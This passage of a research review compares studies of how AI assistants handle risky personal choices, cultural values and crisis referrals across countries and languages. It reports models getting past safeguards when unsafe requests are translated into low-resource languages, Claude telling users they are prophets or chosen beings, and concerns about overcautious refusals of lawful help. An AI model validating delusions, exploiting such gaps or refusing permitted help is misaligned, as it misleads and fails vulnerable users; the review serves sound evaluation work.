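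In 2025, OpenAI also asked about 1,000 people around the world to rank possible responses to contentious requests, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The rankings mostly matched the Spec, and OpenAI revised parts of it where they did not. A sample of this size can reveal that a rule is widely unpopular, but it has too few people from each country to show whether, for example, Kenyans want firmer warnings than Chileans.

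In 2023, Google researchers published DICES, a dataset that includes 990 chatbot conversations rated for safety by people in the United States and India. But the raters were judging other people's conversations. People may well accept risks for themselves that they would want an assistant to discourage a stranger from taking, so these ratings could overstate how much protection users want.

There appears to be no published survey of users in several countries on how an assistant should respond to a risk they have chosen for themselves. The closest evidence comes from research on family involvement, in which people in eleven countries answered questions about their own medical decisions. It shows whom people want to include in those decisions, but not how firmly they want to be warned or whether they would ever want a refusal. The nudge surveys cover firmness better, but they are about steering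 by governments rather than by assistants.

The missing study would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe the diabetic user's fast, the skydiver's jump and the refusal of blood to people in, say, ten countries, and ask which response they would want the assistant to give, ranging from a plain answer to a refusal to help. Each person would answer once for themselves and once for a stranger. Asking some of them again a month later would show how much of the disagreement within each country is real rather than noise.

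## How assistants treat users from different cultures, in tests and in use

Surveys can suggest how much protection people want, but to learn what an assistant does when someone asks for help, researchers write test conversations or study real ones. If users in two countries get different answers, the developer may have intended the difference, as with local emergency numbers, or it may be an accident of training. Few of the tests involve dangerous choices, so most of this evidence relates only indirectly to personal risk.

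### Picking up a user's values from earlier conversations

The user's-values view needs an assistant that can learn what a person cares about and act on it. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested this with health advice. It used written profiles of Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese attitudes to health to create ten imaginary users, or personas, for each culture. Each persona was randomly assigned to hold or not hold each of its culture's values, and those values determined which customs it followed, avoided or was neutral about. For example, the custom of letting a husband or father make medical decisions depended on two Afghan values, family duty and religious observance. A persona with both values followed the custom, a persona with only one was neutral, and a persona with neither avoided it.

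The researchers then used GPT-5.2 to write 18 earlier conversations for each persona, three about health or daily life and 15 on other subjects. They removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but left hints such as a greeting or a mention of halal food. Finally, they asked each model 52 questions from real health forums for each of the 60 personas, giving 3,120 combinations of question and persona.

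GPT-5.2 also wrote a checklist of how a reply should accommodate each persona's customs, and marked the replies against it. The follow rate is how often a model adapted its reply when the persona followed a custom, and the avoid rate is how often it did so when the persona avoided one. For example, a reply to someone who relies on her elders might have to suggest talking to them, while a reply to someone who doesn't could pass by not mentioning them.

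| What the model received | GPT-5.2 follow rate | GPT-5.2 avoid rate | Gemini 2.5 Pro follow rate | Gemini 2.5 Pro avoid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| The question and earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| The same, plus an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
| A plain statement of the persona's customs | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

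When given the earlier conversations, GPT-5.2 had an avoid rate of 51.7% and a follow rate of 6.5%. Its avoid rate was already 47.3% when it had no information about the persona, so the conversations added only 4.4 points. A standard reply that never mentions elders or herbal medicine will suit many people who want neither.

Varadarajan and colleagues interpret this pattern as a Western default. That is plausible, but the test itself probably widens the gap, because leaving something out is easier than adding it. The Chinese personas followed almost eight customs each on average, and a reply about a rash that accommodated all eight would be long and rather strange.

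A low follow rate can also reflect good advice, because some of the customs are dangerous, such as putting off care until an illness is severe or stopping prescribed medicine once the symptoms fade. The scoring instructions make no exception for safety. Under them, GPT-5.2 must fail any reply that omits or contradicts the accommodation, and lean towards failing a reply when it is unclear whether the reply accommodates the custom at all.

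In one worked example from CCBench, a reply fails if it insists on a patient's usual medicine times during Ramadan instead of moving the medicine to after sunset. Insisting could be right if the patient must take the medicine every eight hours. Some checklist items may include a safety condition, as in an example that allows herbal remedies only "when there are no contraindications". Where an item has no safety condition, CCBench penalises a model for declining an unsafe accommodation. The benchmark doesn't score medical accuracy.

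GPT-5.2's marking is also unreliable. Two people who checked 50 replies agreed with each other on 74% of them, but one agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 64% and the other on 62%. That is too much disagreement to measure a rate as low as 6.5% precisely.

CCBench gives little support to the local-standard view. Its personas differ within each culture, so an assistant that applied the culture's customs to everyone would fail many of them. The results are also discouraging for the user's-values view, because the models made little use of hints and often ignored customs even when the researchers stated them outright. An assistant is more likely to learn what a user wants by asking her than by relying on hints, but its developer would still have to check that her answer changes the advice.

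### Asking questions and accepting unusual values

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, tested whether assistants ask in the first place. They sent 20 models 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours that support people's control over their own lives. OpenAI's o3 scored the replies by deducting points for specific faults, and the researchers converted the average scores to percentages.

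The models averaged 12.8% for asking clarifying questions, and twelve of them scored below 10%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 66.9%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit. These models are old, and some newer ones may ask too many questions, as Claude 4.6 did in one of the *Adaptive Capitulation* conversations.

Another set of requests came from users with very odd values, such as a person who would give up money for the sake of palindromic numbers. A model lost points if it steered the user back towards the conventional choice. Meta's models scored 56.2% on average and Anthropic's 23.3%, the lowest of any developer. Yet Anthropic's models were the best at leaving important decisions to the user, scoring 60.7% compared with 21.2% for OpenAI's. Claude might therefore have argued against an unusual commitment,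 such as BASE jumping, and then reminded the user that the decision was theirs.

The scoring of important decisions is open to dispute, because the simulated users explicitly asked the model to decide for them, yet it lost points for making a clear choice. Kassirer and colleagues found that many people like a recommendation when they are torn. The test of odd values is more relevant to personal risk, since an assistant that can't accept a harmless preference for palindromes is unlikely to accept a dangerous preference.

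HumanAgencyBench doesn't vary the user's country or language. *Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents* (Ghanbari Haez, 2026) varies the user's social role and adds gender and age details to otherwise identical stories. Models mostly recommended compromise, but they pressed people in weaker positions to defer more and gave people in stronger positions more support for asserting themselves. Adding a character's gender or age changed how models judged that person's conduct, and gender usually had the largest effect.

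Those findings come from a short summary of doctoral research that gives no figures, and a planned comparison of English, Italian and Persian has no results yet. If the pattern extends to medicine, assistants would give a patient who disagrees with a doctor more encouragement to back down than they would give the doctor. That would be a particular problem for someone who wants to refuse a blood transfusion.

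### Advice about family, work and faith in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found an individualist lean in models' advice. In early 2026, the audit put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users in ten countries. In one, a family is arranging a marriage the user doesn't want. In another, the user's relatives think seeing a therapist would shame them. Two AI judges rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit compared the ratings with values it derived from the World Values Survey.

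On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey values. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, while advice for Japan was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey value. Compared with the surveys, advice about women's careers and arranged marriage was far more individualist, but advice to users who wanted to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential.

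A model might react to the language of a message or to a statement of where the user is from. To separate the two, the audit used four versions of each dilemma:

1. English with no country label
2. the local language with no country label
3. the local language with a country label
4. English with the same country label

The last two differ only in language. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. If these small average differences held in India, switching from English to Hindi would make Claude's advice slightly more family-minded and Gemini's slightly less so.

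No obvious localization policy would explain both shifts, so they are probably accidents of training. The audit used Google Translate, which may also have contributed. All three models also gave more collectivist advice when an English prompt included a country label. But the judges knew the user's country too, and may have rated similar advice differently because of it.

The survey measure is very rough. The audit uses five survey questions for ten dilemmas, so it compares advice about whether to see a therapist with a country's answers about religion. Several of the national values are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, the ends of the survey's scale. The audit describes these values as averages, but that would require everyone in the country to have given the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the differences between countries to fill the scale. In that case, the 0.76 shows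 which way the advice leans, but not how far it is from what people think.

Stretching the scale also helps to produce the most striking results. Japan's survey value is 5.00, the maximum, for four of the ten dilemmas, so the advice could not score above it. Nigeria's value is 1.00, the minimum, for two dilemmas. The Japanese figure is therefore weak evidence for the audit's conclusion that models reflect an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded, though that conclusion may be true.

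The people in the dilemmas also say what they want. One doesn't want to give up her career, another hates the degree her parents chose, and the person whose relatives oppose therapy says, "I feel I genuinely need help." An assistant that followed each user's values would therefore look individualist in every country. Supporters of the local-standard view can fairly cite the audit as evidence that models don't match national opinion, but moving the advice closer to average Nigerian opinion would do little for a Nigerian who is writing because she disagrees with it.

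None of the dilemmas involves a physical risk, so the audit can't show whether a Nigerian skydiver would get fewer warnings than a German one. The closest dilemmas are the one about therapy and one in which the user doubts a treatment a doctor prescribed.

### Knowing a culture and respecting it

Developers might try to solve such problems by teaching models more about the world's cultures. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AdaCultureSafe*, tested whether knowing more about a culture makes a model more respectful of it. They collected about 4,800 descriptions of customs in 22 countries. For each custom, they wrote five factual multiple-choice questions and five prompts that invited the model to insult it.

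Three small models, from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, answered between 81% and 89% of the factual questions correctly, but scored only 54 to 60 out of 100 for respect. When one prompt invited Meta's Llama 3.1 to criticise ancestor worship in Vietnam, it wrote that the practice might be seen as a "moral failing". The correlation between the two scores was close to zero for every model. The models knew most of the customs well, and having few unfamiliar ones to compare would weaken any correlation. Still, they often replied disrespectfully about customs they knew.

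Kang and colleagues then trained Llama to prefer respectful replies that used facts about Chinese culture. Its respect score rose by 12.6 points for China and by an average of 12 points across all 22 countries, with the largest gains for Japan and South Korea. The model seems to have learned to answer respectfully in general, which is encouraging for anyone who wants one procedure to work everywhere.

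"Safety" in this study means avoiding insults, which is different from protecting users from physical harm. An assistant could speak respectfully about Ramadan and still fail to warn a person on insulin about the risks of fasting. The finding does suggest that a model that can explain the religious exemption for illness may not mention it when a sick user needs it, so developers have to test the model's advice as well as its knowledge.

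### Weaker protection in some languages

People who write in low-resource languages, which have relatively little text for training models, may get less protection. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages and got past a leading model's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. The 79% figure counts a request as successful if it worked in any of several languages, so the rate for a single language was lower.

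Those researchers were trying to defeat the safeguards, which most users never do. But a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when nobody was trying to get round the safeguards. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) describes another 2024 test in which all four models gave significantly more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. *UbuntuGuard* and *TWGuard* found related weaknesses in guard models.

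Researchers disagree about why models often fail to refuse harmful requests in lower-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that requests in these languages were only weakly connected to the patterns inside models that represent harm in English. Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture made little difference. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models do distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in these languages, but often fail to act on that distinction by refusing. Models need better safety training in these languages if the first explanation is right, but a lighter adjustment may be enough if the second is. The second paper reports that changing how a model used the distinction improved safety without retraining.

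Both could be true of different models and languages. Either way, this variation doesn't support the local-standard view, because nobody in these studies set a looser standard for speakers of Zulu or Albanian on the grounds that they accept more danger. A request for a suicide method should get the same protection in any language under every view that keeps some basic limits for everyone.

Most of these experiments used requests that a model should refuse from anyone, so more refusals meant better results. More refusals aren't better when someone asks for help with a lawful fast or climb. If a developer closed the gap by making its model generally more cautious in Somali, a healthy Somali speaker might no longer get help preparing for Ramadan. A fair test would also measure how often the model helps with requests it should help with.

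The newest guard models cover many more languages, 17 in one case and 119 in another, but much of their training data was machine-translated from English. Translated examples may miss how people in a particular place talk about wanting to die, or about a relative who controls when they eat.

### Crisis lines for the wrong country

However protective one thinks assistants should be, they should refer people to different sources of help in different countries, but sometimes they don't. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested how language models handle mental-health crises. The researchers ran their tests outside the United States, yet the models commonly gave generic or American contact details. *Between Help and Harm* calls this potentially harmful because it undermines trust and keeps people from help when they most need it.

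A model can't choose the right crisis line number without the user's location. It could ask, give the number for a country the user has mentioned, or point to an international directory of crisis lines. Language alone is a poor guide, since a Spanish speaker could be in Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), which scores models on mental health, describes the best kind of reply as one that includes accurate local crisis lines and how to reach them.

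Some developers deliberately tailor crisis referrals to the user's country. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes a research chatbot that screens people for depression. When its safety system detects a crisis, it interrupts the session and refers the user to services listed for their country. British users get Samaritans, a telephone helpline, and Shout, a text service. Users in China get major psychiatric hospitals, including one in Beijing and one in Shanghai.

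Such lists are weak because places within one country can be far apart. Someone in a village in Yunnan would need days to reach either of those hospitals by road, so a telephone line would be more useful that night.

### What real conversations show

Tests use invented users, and real ones may behave differently. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and about one in 1,300 carried a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's beliefs about reality. Moderate or severe risks of distorting beliefs, values or actions appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and fewer than 1% of those about software.

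Actual harm was harder to detect. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

Some of the riskiest conversations were religious. Claude repeatedly told users that they really were prophets, divine beings or chosen for a mission, without suggesting that they talk to a professional. If someone believed that God had ordered them to stop eating, the same agreement could be deadly, even though it might look like respect for their values.

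Claude Opus 4.5 classified these conversations, and a model may struggle to tell a delusion from ordinary faith. Hearing God's voice is alarming in some congregations and a normal part of prayer in others. Sharma and colleagues found that the model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model and the human could still disagree about what is serious.

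They also argue that an assistant risks disempowering users when it replaces their values with its own, even with good intentions. This claim is part of the definition they started from, rather than a finding in favour of the user's-values view. They do accept that when a user is in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before concern for the user's independence, a limit that all three views could share.

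In 2025, Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic studied the values that Claude expressed in about 308,000 conversations. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of them, reframed those values in about 7% and strongly resisted them in 3%. According to *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, the values Claude expressed emphasised personal autonomy. The low rate of resistance suggests that these older versions of Claude seldom opposed their users' values. But the percentages don't show whether Claude was respecting users' considered choices or flattering everyone.

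Sharma and colleagues present their main results by topic, not by country, so the results don't show whether Claude protects Norwegians more than Indonesians. Counts of injuries or complaints in each country would help but would be hard to interpret. A country might have many complaints because users there get worse answers, because it has more users, or because its regulator makes complaining easy. A person who was refused sensible advice about a fast would probably never report it.

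### Separating deliberate localization from accidents

Developers localize deliberately when they decide what should change from place to place and can explain why, as with HopeBot's referral lists and OpenAI's policy of adapting language and tone. The weak safeguards in low-resource languages have no such justification. Assistants fail in the opposite way when they give American crisis numbers to users outside the United States, because the answer should change with the user's location but doesn't.

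When an assistant treats users from two cultures differently, the difference can look like cultural sensitivity. Suppose an assistant warned Indonesian users about fasting with diabetes less often than it warned Norwegians. Its developer might say that it was respecting Islam, when the model had actually learned fewer medical warnings in Indonesian. A developer that says it adapted an assistant to a culture should be able to show a rule written before anyone measured the difference.

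In a direct test, researchers would send a model the three users' requests about fasting, BASE jumping and refusing blood. As in the audit, they would vary the language and the country label separately. They would then add a fact that ought to change the advice, such as that the nearest hospital is six hours away. Raters who didn't know the user's country would record whether the model warned the user, asked a question, withheld details or refused to help, and whether its medical facts were right.

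A test would need to repeat each request many times, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If the model refused 5% of Norwegian users and 30% of Indonesian users, about 36 replies per country would be enough to detect the gap four times out of five. Detecting a gap between 5% and 10% as reliably would take about 435 replies per country.

If refusals rose when only the country label changed, that would suggest the model was reacting to nationality, and the developer would have to say whether it had intended that. If they rose only when the language changed, poor translation or uneven safety training would be a more likely explanation. If the model gave earlier and firmer warnings in every language when the hospital was far away, that would suggest it was adapting to the danger, which supporters of all three views want.
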